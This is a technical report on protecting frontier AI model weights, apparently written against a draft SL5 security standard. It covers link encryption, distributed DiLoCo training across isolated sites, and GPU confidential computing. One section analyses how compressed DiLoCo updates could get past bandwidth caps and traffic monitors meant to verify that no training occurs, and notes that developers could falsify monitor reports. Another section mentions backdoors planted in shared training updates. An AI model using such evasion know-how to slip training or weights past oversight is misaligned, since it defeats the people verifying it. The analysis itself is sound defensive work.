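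Fast links once required frequent key changes because the original 32-bit packet counter ran out within minutes. In 2013, IEEE added a 64-bit counter, which lasts more than 17,000 years at 400 Gb/s. Each frame carries only the lower half of the counter, so the longer version adds no bytes. Staff can now choose a key-change schedule, such as every few hours, to limit how much data a stolen key would expose.

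The way the encryptors agree on temporary keys also determines whether an attacker who steals a long-term key can decrypt recorded traffic. IPsec normally creates fresh secrets for each key exchange and then deletes them, so someone who later steals an encryptor's long-term private key cannot use it to decrypt old traffic. When MACsec uses a pre-placed key, the temporary keys cross the link encrypted under that key, so anyone who steals it can decrypt all traffic recorded while it was in use.

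### The move to post-quantum algorithms

A large quantum computer could break the methods that IPsec has traditionally used to agree on keys. No such machine is publicly known, but an attacker could record traffic now and decrypt it if one is built. AES with 256-bit keys should remain safe, so the main changes are to key agreement and digital signatures. NSA's new suite, CNSA 2.0, uses ML-KEM-1024 for key agreement and ML-DSA-87 for most signatures.

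NSA's guidance from December 2024 sets three dates for US national security systems, with some exceptions:

- From January 1, 2027, new purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0.
- By the end of 2030, agencies must phase out equipment that cannot support it.
- By the end of 2031, agencies must use the new algorithms.

Private labs do not have to meet these dates, but suppliers of high-security encryptors do if they want to keep selling to the government. Products are still in transition. NSA has added CNSA 2.0 to its package for campus wireless networks as an "objective", meaning a feature it prefers but does not yet require. General Dynamics lists CNSA support without saying which version, and Viasat promotes new hardware as a step towards "future-ready cryptography" without naming an algorithm. A lab that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 should ask for ML-KEM in writing before it buys.

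Pre-placed 256-bit keys already resist quantum attacks because they do not depend on the public-key methods that a quantum computer could break. IPsec can mix such a key into its normal exchange, so an attacker would need both the key and a quantum computer to read recorded traffic. This is a useful precaution until quantum-resistant algorithms arrive. However, staff have to deliver the keys to every site and keep them secret.

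### When an encryptor fails

A high-security encryptor fails closed: if it breaks, it stops all traffic instead of letting any through unencrypted. Putting two in series therefore makes the link less reliable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each box works 99.9% of the time and that failures are independent. Both boxes at one site work together for

0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8%

of the time, which leaves about 17.5 hours of outage a year. A second pair beside the first reduces this sharply, because traffic stops only when both pairs are down. The chance of that is about 0.002 × 0.002, or 2 minutes a year.

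A complete link has a pair at each end, so traffic passes through four boxes.

| Arrangement | Share of time down | Outage a year |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.1% | 8.8 hours |
| Two in series, at one site | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
| Two such pairs in parallel | 0.0004% | 2 minutes |
| Four in series, a complete link | 0.4% | 35 hours |
| Two complete links in parallel | 0.0016% | 8 minutes |

Manufacturers claim reliability above 99.9%. General Dynamics gives more than 99.99% for its E-Series chassis, and at 99.99% four encryptors in series would be down for about 3.5 hours a year. Viasat says its encryptor supports 99.999% in designs with a spare unit. These are sales figures and may leave out downtime caused by mistakes in setting up or updating the encryptors.

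The results for parallel links are optimistic because failures are often not independent. An expired certificate, a faulty update or a power cut can stop both links at once. If just 1% of the 35 hours of outage came from such shared causes, they would add 21 minutes a year, more than twice the 8 minutes in the table. Giving the two links separate power supplies and cable routes helps, as does updating one link at a time.

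Thiergart and colleagues have not yet specified how labs should arrange spare encryptors. A spare path needs the same two layers of encryption as the main one. Otherwise, an attacker could cut the main cable to force traffic onto a weaker route. Fully duplicating the main path brings the total to eight encryptors for each pair of sites.

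## Can one training run span several isolated sites?

Encrypted links between sites can easily carry code and documents, but training one model across those sites requires sending far more data between them. Developers want to do it because a single location may lack the power or land for the cluster they need. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that Sevilla and Troynikov concluded in 2025 that linking data centres was feasible and would get around local power limits. Their example joined 23 large data centres with 4,800 km of fibre and drew 10 GW in total.

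Google has carried out a much smaller run. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that his team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) call this speed comparison somewhat contrived in their technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, because a serious large-scale project would arrange more bandwidth in advance.

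### Two terabytes per exchange

In ordinary synchronous training, all sites average their gradients at every step. With a trillion parameters and 2 bytes per gradient, two sites must each send the other 2 TB per step. If D sites pass data around a ring, each sends 2(D − 1)/D times the size of the gradients, so the volume per site rises to 3.5 TB with eight sites.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, take 10 seconds as a rough step time for a model of 671 billion parameters. If the trillion-parameter model also needs 10 seconds, an exchange at 800 Gb/s takes 20 seconds, twice as long as the computation. Accelerators that wait for the exchange compute for only a third of the time. At 10 Gb/s, the exchange takes about 27 minutes and the accelerators compute for 0.6% of the time.

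Sharding divides the gradients among a site's accelerators, which lets many machines send their parts at once but does not reduce the total. If a thousand accelerators hold 2 GB each, 2 TB still has to cross the link between the sites.

Overlapping the exchange with computation helps more. The accelerators calculate gradients layer by layer, starting with the last layer, so they can send the first gradients while calculating the rest. With perfect overlap, a step takes as long as the slower of computation and exchange. At 800 Gb/s, a step still takes 20 seconds, and the link would need at least 1.6 Tb/s for the exchange to add no time.

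Compression reduces the volume itself:

| Data per exchange | At 800 Gb/s | At 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (16 bits per number) | 20 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 0.5 TB (4 bits per number) | 5 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 14 GB (compressed 146-fold) | 0.14 seconds | 11 seconds |

In a test by Douillard, Rush and colleagues on a model with 2 billion parameters, 4-bit compression raised the loss by only 0.09%, but 2-bit compression raised it by 32%. The 146-fold figure comes from Covenant-72B, whose developers reported a negligible drop in quality, according to Rahman. The Covenant-72B method stores whatever the compression leaves out and adds it to the next update. Both results come from training methods that exchange data only periodically, so they do not show that a lab could compress gradients as heavily when exchanging them at every step.

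### DiLoCo, step by step

The best-known of these methods is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which dates from 2023. One round works like this:

1. All M sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others. Site m ends up with weights θₘ.
3. Each site computes how far its weights have moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
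4. The sites exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. Every site applies the same "outer" update to the original weights θ and starts the next round from the result.

The outer update uses momentum, a running memory v of earlier rounds:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − λ(Δ + μv)

The developer chooses μ, which sets how long the memory lasts, and λ, which sets the size of the update. With μ = 0 and λ = 1, the sites would average their weights, but momentum gives much better models.

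The differences contain one number per parameter, so each exchange is still 2 TB, but the sites make one only every H steps. With 500 steps of 10 seconds each, the sites compute for 83 minutes and then exchange for 27 minutes at 10 Gb/s. The accelerators are busy about three-quarters of the time, up from 0.6%.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different times, which avoids a single large burst of traffic. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, adds a central program that averages the fragments from whichever sites are ready, so one broken site does not stop the others.

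Douillard, Rush and colleagues used 24 fragments and synchronised each one every 24 steps. On the trillion-parameter model, this schedule would send 83 GB per step, which would require about 67 Gb/s in each direction, or 17 Gb/s with 4-bit compression.

### How much quality it costs

The same team compared Decoupled DiLoCo, with eight groups of accelerators, against ordinary training. The table gives average benchmark scores.

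| Model size | Text, ordinary | Text, DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 52.3 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Decoupled DiLoCo's text scores are practically equal to those of ordinary training from 5 billion parameters up. Its image scores are slightly lower at every size, although the team describes the overall performance as matching. In a simulation of the 5-billion-parameter model at two data centres with one-second steps, ordinary training needed 104 Gb/s to keep the accelerators computing 90% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 1.7 Gb/s, or 0.43 Gb/s with 4-bit compression.

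These results are encouraging for sites with a modest network link, but they say little about sites that exchange data much less often. The longer the copies train separately, the further they drift apart, and the less useful their average becomes. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, give a limit on this drift for a simplified form of training. The average squared distance between two sites' weights is at most

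2η²σ²H

where η is the learning rate of the local training and σ² measures how much gradients vary between batches of data. Doubling the interval H therefore doubles the limit.

Rahman estimates the resulting loss with a formula fitted to published experiments. For a model of 250 billion parameters, the useful share of computing power is about 1 − 0.05 × log₁₀(H), or 91% at H = 50 steps. Having many copies causes a separate and often larger loss, so a few large sites should do better than dozens of small ones.

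### Does DiLoCo get past a bandwidth limit?

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether DiLoCo could defeat limits on the traffic between groups of accelerators. They wanted an outside inspector to be able to confirm that a developer was only running models and not training new ones, which is a different purpose from SL5's.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model of 8 billion parameters on two servers with two GPUs each. Ordinary training moved more than 10 TB between the servers. DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps, moved about 100 GB, but each exchange still caused a traffic spike of 150 to 200 MB/s. Running a finished model produced only about 10 kB/s of traffic. An alarm set at 1 MB/s easily detected the DiLoCo run.

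The result covers only basic DiLoCo. If 1 MB/s were a hard limit, exchanging 16 GB of that model's differences would take 4.4 hours, or less than two minutes with the 146-fold compression reported for Covenant-72B. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such compression, and they warn that better methods may evade the limits. Their monitoring software also ran on the developer's own machines, where the developer could falsify its reports.

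The bandwidth cap on a weight enclave can still stop the weights from leaving, even if some compressed training updates fit through it.

### One exchange a day, by courier

The SL5 draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires encrypted drives for transfers above the cap. One 2 TB exchange a day averages about 185 Mb/s, well above the 1 Mb/s cap used as an example earlier, so it would have to go by drive. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule.

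Transport is manageable for two sites. Each copies its differences onto a drive, which takes 27 minutes at 10 Gb/s, and a courier carries the drive to the other site. Both sites then calculate the same average. Eight sites swapping drives directly would need 56 deliveries a day. If one site did all the averaging, 14 deliveries would be enough, but each exchange would involve two journeys.

The training is the harder part. If sites exchange updates once a day and each step takes 10 seconds, a site takes 8,640 steps between exchanges. That is 17 times the interval in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test and 360 times the interval in Google's. A 90-day run would have only 90 outer updates. Rahman's formula would put the loss at about 20% of the computing power, but it may not hold for intervals so far beyond the 50 steps in his worked example.

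The sites also have to decide whether to keep training while the drives are on the road. If they stop for a six-hour journey, they lose a quarter of the day, but if they continue, the update arrives 2,160 steps late. According to *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), Streaming DiLoCo's developers found negligible harm from delays of up to five steps, but updates that arrive a whole round late make training worse.

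With LACCO, each site keeps two versions of the weights and trains one while the averaged changes to the other are in transit. In tests, it achieved a lower loss than earlier methods that train during the exchange. The scheme would suit couriers, since a journey could last as long as a round of training without holding up the sites. But the largest model tested had 0.5 billion parameters, and all the exchanges went over networks.

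A method from Koneputugodage and colleagues could reduce the number of deliveries. In one version, randomly chosen pairs of sites average their weights, which roughly halves the expected squared distance between the sites' weights and the mean across all sites. A missed delivery would then leave the copies only a little further apart. Their experiments also ran over networks, with models of up to about a billion parameters.

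Training this way also creates security problems that a single enclave does not have. Every site holds a complete copy of the model, so a thief can choose the least protected one. An intruder at one site could plant a backdoor in the differences that site sends, and the outer update would spread it to all the others. Splitting the model so that no site held all of it would prevent the first problem, but the sites would then have to exchange data within every step, which is too often for couriers.

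### Reinforcement learning and small updates

The draft's one speculative example of training that might still work across isolated sites is reinforcement learning with gradients exchanged daily on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe this process as a lot of inference combined with a little conventional training.

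A daily exchange is more plausible in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. If generating and scoring a batch of attempts made each step last ten minutes, a site would take 144 steps a day, fewer than the 500 between exchanges in the DiLoCo test. Thiergart and colleagues do not work out the example or cite a test of it, and reinforcement learning may tolerate drift between copies of the model less well than pretraining.

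Another option is to train in one enclave and use the others only to generate attempts. A billion tokens of attempts would take up 4 GB at 4 bytes per token, and could leave an enclave in about nine hours under a 1 Mb/s cap. Couriers would carry the new weights back to the generating enclaves, but the attempts would still come from a model at least several hours out of date, and learning from outdated attempts can be less effective.

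A lab could also train fewer parameters. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. If the additions had a billion parameters, an update would be 2 GB and would take 4.4 hours to send out under the same cap. It could apparently travel through the wider SL5 Network instead of on a drive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left both LoRA and reinforcement learning for future work.

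Isolation does not affect work that never requires sites to exchange data. A lab with three enclaves could train a different model in each, but each model could be no larger than its site can support.

### Could a long-distance link be made safe enough?

All these difficulties follow from the ban on direct links, and Thiergart and colleagues are not certain that the ban is necessary. They ask whether a long-distance connection can be secured against a leading state, even with several validated encryptors in series, but do not give the arguments on either side.

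One argument for allowing a link between sites is that an attacker would have to get through two encryptors from different makers. The US government already relies on similar equipment for classified data. The SL5 draft itself allows doubly encrypted links to carry secret research code, but not traffic between enclaves.

Couriers are not obviously safer. Two sites exchanging drives every day for 90 days would make 180 deliveries, and each would give someone a chance to steal a drive, bribe a courier or swap in a drive with malicious firmware.

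The case against a link is that flaws in the encryptors could give an SL5 attacker undetected access for the whole training run, while someone would probably notice a missing drive. A fast link would also bypass the outbound cap, so an intruder who defeated the encryptors could take the weights in seconds.

The training updates are worth stealing, because anyone who could decrypt all of them, and who knew the starting weights and the settings of the outer update, could repeat every update and reproduce the finished model. In pretraining, the starting weights are random numbers, which a developer may not have thought to keep secret. But a single stolen drive contains only one site's changes for one day.

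Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because it depends partly on what leading states can do to certified encryptors, and those states keep that secret. A slow link might be a compromise. With 146-fold compression, one exchange a day would need only about 1.3 Mb/s. If hardware capped the link at that speed, copying 2 TB of weights would take 146 days. A slow link would suit reinforcement learning best, because the run would start from an already trained model. The lab could deliver that model by drive, so an eavesdropper who decrypted the updates would still lack the weights they apply to. The model would have to tolerate heavy compression and daily exchanges together, and published tests have not covered that combination or a model of this size.

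## How is traffic between accelerators encrypted?

Even within one building, a training run sends weights and gradients over thousands of cables, through switches and past host processors. An insider could attach a probe to a cable, and an intruder who controls a switch or host could copy the traffic passing through it. The accelerators and network cards have to encrypt this traffic themselves, because the boxes that encrypt traffic between sites are too slow and bulky. A Vera Rubin GPU can send 14,400 Gb/s over the scale-up fabric, by the higher of NVIDIA's two published figures. Encrypting that much traffic would take 36 of the fastest encryptor modules described earlier. At 360 W each, they would draw about 13 kW for a single GPU.

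### Trusted execution environments

Encryption protects data in storage and on a cable, but a chip has to decrypt data before computing on it. A trusted execution environment confines the decrypted data to hardware that the machine's administrators and host software cannot read.

On server processors, this usually takes the form of a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the host. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor gives each virtual machine its own temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the machine writes to memory. The plaintext exists only inside the processor, so a thief who reads the memory chips gets only encrypted data.

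NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation. In confidential mode, the GPU puts most of its memory in a protected region that the host and other devices cannot read. A hardware firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations that set how the chip behaves. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million locations on an H100 GPU from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what all of these registers do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why they remain readable.

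Confidential mode also restricts the management controller in each server to reading basic information about the GPU card's health, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). This would make it harder for an intruder on the management network to reach the data in the GPU, though the intruder could still switch the server off.

### How a GPU proves what it is

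Before a lab sends its weights to a GPU, it needs to know that the GPU is genuine and runs the right firmware. Attestation provides a signed proof of both. On an H100, it works roughly like this:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA fuses a secret identity key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It records a hash of each component and combines some of these hashes with the fused secret to create an attestation key.
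3. A verifier inside the confidential virtual machine checks the chain of certificates from the GPU up to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case an attacker has replaced the one that came with the driver.
4. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records, and the verifier compares them with NVIDIA's published reference values.
5. If everything matches, the lab releases its secrets, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

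This exchange normally happens once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. It therefore adds no time to each training step.

The verifier that Gu and colleagues studied contacts NVIDIA's online services, which an air gap would block. It downloads the reference values from one service and uses another to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificates. An isolated lab would have to import this information and run its own copy of the services. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate, the lab's verifiers would keep accepting it until the next import.

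### From the host to the first accelerator

A GPU cannot normally read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary host memory that both can reach. Anyone who controls the host can reach it too, so the data is encrypted before it goes in. The driver, the software that operates the GPU, runs inside the virtual machine. It encrypts a batch of tokens or a block of weights and writes the result to the buffer. The GPU fetches it over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, then checks the authentication tag and decrypts the data into its protected region. Results come back the same way under a different key.

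The driver and the GPU create these keys at start-up. They first agree on a master secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret without sending it over the link. They then derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100:

- 32 protect bulk data. The GPU has eight copy engines, and each uses separate keys for the two directions and for ordinary programs and system software.
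- 6 protect traffic with the processor that manages the GPU.
- 6 protect traffic with the GPU's security processor.

The confidential virtual machine therefore has a copy of every key that protects the host link. An attacker who breaks into that machine can read the data without breaking any encryption.

Some control information also crosses the host's memory unencrypted. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but not most of the information used to queue them. An attacker on the host could see when commands ran, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The timing of encrypted transfers can also reveal their size.

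PCIe link encryption would replace most of this software. With Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the hardware at each end of the link encrypts everything that crosses it. According to Synopsys' *Secure High-Speed Interfaces with Ultra Low Latency Encryption & Authentication*, the standard uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys and 96-bit tags, and protects against replayed packets.

IDE secures the link, but giving the GPU access to the virtual machine's private memory requires a second standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). The virtual machine first verifies the GPU by attestation. If it accepts the GPU, the processor lets the GPU read and write the private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. Both the processor and the GPU have to support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them has to pass the encrypted traffic through.

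These features have been slow to arrive. Nertney and Mandakolathur described them in August 2025 as a faster alternative for Blackwell GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on bounce buffers as of NVIDIA's driver release 590. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and more support is planned for later versions.

### From one accelerator to the next

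GPUs in the same server or rack exchange data over NVLink, and how well NVIDIA protects this traffic depends on the generation.

NVIDIA's first confidential mode on Hopper worked with only one GPU at a time. A later mode, Protected PCIe, assigns eight GPUs and the four switches that join them to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the host and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext, which NVIDIA says it did to improve performance. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so a lab can detect an impostor switch, but not someone recording the signals on an NVLink connection.

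Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, but software support came later. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed the B200, a Blackwell GPU, only for single-GPU use, although Nertney and Mandakolathur described an eight-GPU mode that same month. A user later reported in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, that servers with eight B200s worked with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a newer software package also list multi-GPU use of the B200.

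NVLink can join all 72 Blackwell GPUs in a GB300 rack, but NVIDIA's published support for encrypted NVLink on Blackwell covers groups of up to eight.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform is meant to close this gap. NVIDIA describes the NVL72 rack as a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to protect a whole rack this way. The racks are reaching customers, and NVIDIA was describing deployments in Europe by July 2026. No independent test of the 72-GPU domain appears to be public, so a lab should ask which driver and firmware versions enable the protection.

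The table follows a block of weights through a Blackwell server with encrypted NVLink.

| Where the data is | Form | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | The lab, which releases it after attestation |
| The virtual machine's private memory | Encrypted in the memory chips, plaintext inside the processor | The processor |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted | The driver and the first GPU |
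| First GPU | Plaintext | No key needed |
| NVLink | Encrypted | Probably the two GPUs |
| Second GPU | Plaintext | No key needed |

The entry for NVLink is uncertain because NVIDIA has published few details. Gu and colleagues expect each pair of GPUs to need its own key, which would mean 28 keys for eight GPUs and 2,556 for 72.

Some switches can add up gradients in transit, which reduces traffic. A switch cannot add encrypted numbers, so a lab has to give up this feature or let the switches decrypt the data. Switches that decrypt the data hold plaintext, so they need the same protection as the GPUs.

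### UALink, AMD and Google

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink that can connect up to 1,024 accelerators. The latest version of its specification includes a security layer called UALinkSec, according to SemiWiki. In January, *Securing UALink* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026) introduced a ready-made circuit for this layer from the chip-design company Synopsys. SemiWiki describes the circuit as the first to comply with the specification. Chip designers still have to build the circuit into an accelerator before a lab can buy one that uses it.

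Synopsys' *Secure UALink Interfaces with UALinkSec Security Modules* lists authentication as optional, which is a risk if a lab leaves it off. AES-GCM without its tag still hides the data, but an attacker can change the data without reading it. In the notation used earlier, someone who adds a pattern D to the encrypted message C gets

C ⊕ D = (P ⊕ D) ⊕ S

The receiver removes the keystream S and gets P ⊕ D, the original message with chosen bits flipped. An attacker could use this to corrupt gradients. The SL5 draft requires encryption that also detects changes, so a lab following it would have to turn authentication on.

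AMD's Helios rack is based on open standards, including UALink and Ultra Ethernet, according to VentureBeat, but it is unclear whether AMD encrypts the traffic between the rack's accelerators. Google connects its in-house accelerators, called TPUs, through its own interconnect and does not appear to have published whether it encrypts that link. Labs that use either company's chips would need to ask the company.

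### Why remote direct memory access complicates encryption

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs fills about 139 racks of 72, so much of its traffic has to leave the rack and cross the scale-out fabric. Most training clusters send this traffic by remote direct memory access (RDMA). A network card reads data directly from one machine's memory and sends it to a card in another machine, which writes it directly into that machine's memory. This saves time because the host processors do not handle the data.

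RDMA makes encryption harder because the data never passes through software on the host, so that software cannot encrypt it. The network cards have to encrypt it at full speed, which on Vera Rubin means at least 1,600 Gb/s for every GPU.

The card is also outside the GPU's protected region. In confidential mode, it can read only data that the GPU has placed in unprotected memory, so the GPU has to encrypt the data first. The alternative is to verify the card by attestation and admit it to the trusted environment through TDISP. The GPU could then give the card plaintext, but a flaw in the card's firmware would expose that data.

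An attacker who can insert forged packets into the network may also be able to overwrite a model's weights. An RDMA packet specifies where in memory the receiving card should write, and ordinary RDMA has no cryptographic check on who sent it. An authentication tag prevents this forgery, but the card still has to reject replayed packets while accepting genuine ones that arrive late or out of order, which is harder when the network spreads traffic over many paths.

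### Four ways to encrypt the scale-out fabric

The available schemes differ in where they encrypt traffic and how they manage keys. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* describes a move from MACsec and IPsec towards Ultra Ethernet. Google's PSP is another option. All of these are for Ethernet or IP networks, so a lab using InfiniBand would need a different scheme.

With hop-by-hop MACsec, the lab has to trust every switch, and each cable needs its own key. A network with three layers of switches and full capacity throughout has about 30,000 cables for 10,000 endpoints.

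IPsec can run from one network card to another, so the switches between them see only encrypted data. If every endpoint shares a different key with every other endpoint, the number of keys is

n(n − 1)/2 = 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

IPsec uses a separate key for each direction, which doubles the total to 99,990,000. Each card would have to store 19,998 keys. At 32 bytes per key, they take up 640 kB, excluding counters and addresses. If the lab changed every key once an hour, the cluster would have to create nearly 28,000 new keys a second.

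In practice, most accelerators exchange data with only some of the others. If each had 64 partners, the cluster would need 640,000 one-way keys. But the partners can change between jobs, and some models require accelerators to exchange data with many more partners, so the cards need room for more keys.

Google designed PSP to reduce the amount of data a card has to store. Each card holds a master key, from which it derives a different key for each connection and gives it to the sender over a secure channel. Every packet carries its connection's number, so the receiving card can recalculate the key whenever it needs it:

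connection key = F(master key, connection number)

F is a function whose output nobody can predict without the master key. Receivers therefore do not need to store a key for each connection, but senders do. An attacker who steals a card's master key can decrypt all the traffic sent to that card while the key is in use.

Ultra Ethernet, a family of standards for AI and scientific computing, includes a security layer that goes further by letting a whole group share one secret. Each member can use it to derive the keys of all the others:

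key for sender i = F(group key, i)

Giving each sender its own key prevents two senders from encrypting messages with the same key and counter value, which would expose those messages.

| Scheme | Where data can be in plaintext | Keys for 10,000 endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec, cable by cable | In every switch and network card | About 30,000 |
| IPsec, all pairs | In the network cards | 99,990,000 |
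| PSP, all pairs | In the network cards | 10,000 master keys, and up to 99,990,000 derived from them |
| Ultra Ethernet, one group | In the network cards | 1 group key, and 10,000 derived from it |

The group key is by far the easiest to manage but does the most damage if stolen, because the thief could read all the group's traffic and impersonate any member. Whenever the lab removes one machine, it also has to replace the key on every remaining machine. The lab could reduce these risks by creating a separate group for each training job and attesting every accelerator before letting it join.

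None of the four schemes protects data between the GPU and the network card, because the card encrypts it. A lab that wants to protect the whole path has to encrypt in the GPU as well, or encrypt the PCIe link and trust the card.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect data even if an attacker controls the host. Under their version of control SC-8(1), accelerators in a weight enclave must encrypt all data sent over chip-to-chip links such as NVLink and UALink. Data must also be encrypted when it arrives at the accelerator. The accelerator must cut off the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and must finish encrypting the data and results before restoring access.

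SC-8(1) does not name the scale-out fabric, but the rule on encrypting data before the host can access it would still apply to anything the accelerator writes to host memory for a network card to read. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a card reads directly from the accelerator, and a later draft should clarify this.

SC-49 makes the accelerator its own security domain. The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can read, and even the host's most privileged software cannot override it. IA-3 requires accelerators to authenticate each other before they exchange data, without relying on the host to confirm their identities. They must also support remote attestation. A related control, SC-28(3), requires them to keep their keys in dedicated hardware that the host cannot read.

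The table compares these requirements with what is publicly known about Blackwell.

| Requirement | Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Encrypt links between accelerators | Yes, for up to eight GPUs |
| Prove identity and firmware by attestation | Yes |
| Authenticate other accelerators without the host | Unclear |
| Control memory isolation without the host | No, according to Thiergart and colleagues |
| Protect plaintext against physical tampering | Only against basic attacks |

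The most serious gap is the dependence on the host's processor. NVIDIA's design trusts everything inside the confidential virtual machine, including its operating system, the GPU driver and the training software. That is a lot of code, and Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. They list 12 studies that found security flaws in Intel's and AMD's environments. Vera Rubin may not solve this, because its security domain also includes the rack's 36 processors.

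Thiergart and colleagues also criticise vendors for leaving physical attacks out of their threat models. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on trusted execution environments. The criticism is slightly too strong for NVIDIA, because Nertney and Mandakolathur say the company aims to stop basic physical attacks, such as a probe on a PCIe or memory connection, but not "sophisticated" ones. Opening a chip's package to probe its internal wiring would count as sophisticated.

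This exclusion matters less in a guarded Red Zone than in a rented data centre, because an attacker would first have to bring the equipment inside. But an SL5 attacker could recruit an insider or tamper with hardware before delivery. The draft therefore requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including in the accelerator's computing cores, and suggests that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects tampering.

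### Designs that do not trust the host

Two research designs suggest that accelerators can do without a trusted host processor.

Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The host still delivers the model and the data, but only in encrypted form. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order to guard against an intruder leaking data by combining harmless operations.

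ITX, which researchers at Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore presented in 2023, takes a similar approach. A separate security chip starts each job and provides attestation, and encryption circuits in the accelerator decrypt data as it arrives over PCIe. Data owners encrypt their data with keys they release only after attestation, so the host never has the keys. Graphcore built experimental support for ITX into its GC200 accelerator.

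The GC200 also has an advantage against physical attacks, because it keeps working data in memory on the same chip as its computing cores. A GPU's main memory is on separate chips in the same package, which gives an attacker more connections to probe. But the GC200 has only about 900 MB of this on-chip memory, so holding 2 TB of weights would take more than 2,200 GC200s. A larger model could use external memory, but the accelerator would have to encrypt everything it stored there.

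Removing the host from the trusted base means the accelerator's firmware has to take over jobs the host used to do, such as checking the order of tasks, and mistakes in that firmware become more dangerous. Labs would also need new debugging tools, because ordinary ones rely on the host being able to look inside the accelerator.

A lab cannot add these features to chips it already owns. Thiergart and colleagues say that security hardware takes years to develop and that labs need to involve chip makers while a design is still at the planning stage. They leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. NVIDIA now offers a "Confidential Bare-Metal" option for AI labs that run their models on dedicated machines. It keeps the machines' provider outside the trusted boundary, which is a more limited goal than protecting the accelerators from the lab's own hosts.

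## How much does encryption slow training?

Encrypting the traffic between accelerators slows training mainly where the accelerators are already waiting for data. This waiting is called exposed communication, because no computation hides it. If exposed communication takes up a share f of each training step, and encryption makes it s times slower, the step grows by

f(s − 1)

With f at 15%, a slowdown of 1.1 makes the step 1.5% longer, and a slowdown of 4 makes it 45% longer.

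The formula is reliable only while s is small, because a large s can expose communication that was hidden behind computation. Suppose a step has 10 seconds of computation and 8 seconds of communication that fully overlaps with it, so f is zero. With s at 1.1, the communication takes 8.8 seconds and the step still takes 10. With s at 4, the communication takes 32 seconds, which lengthens the step to 32 seconds.

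The formula does not include every source of slowdown. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the host processor also has to encrypt the commands and data it sends to each GPU. Most published tests switch the whole mode on or off, including encryption of the host's memory, so they measure the combined slowdown.

### Tests on eight GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares training with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs. The runs used the same disks and differed only in the GPUs' confidential mode and Intel's TDX. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in the result.

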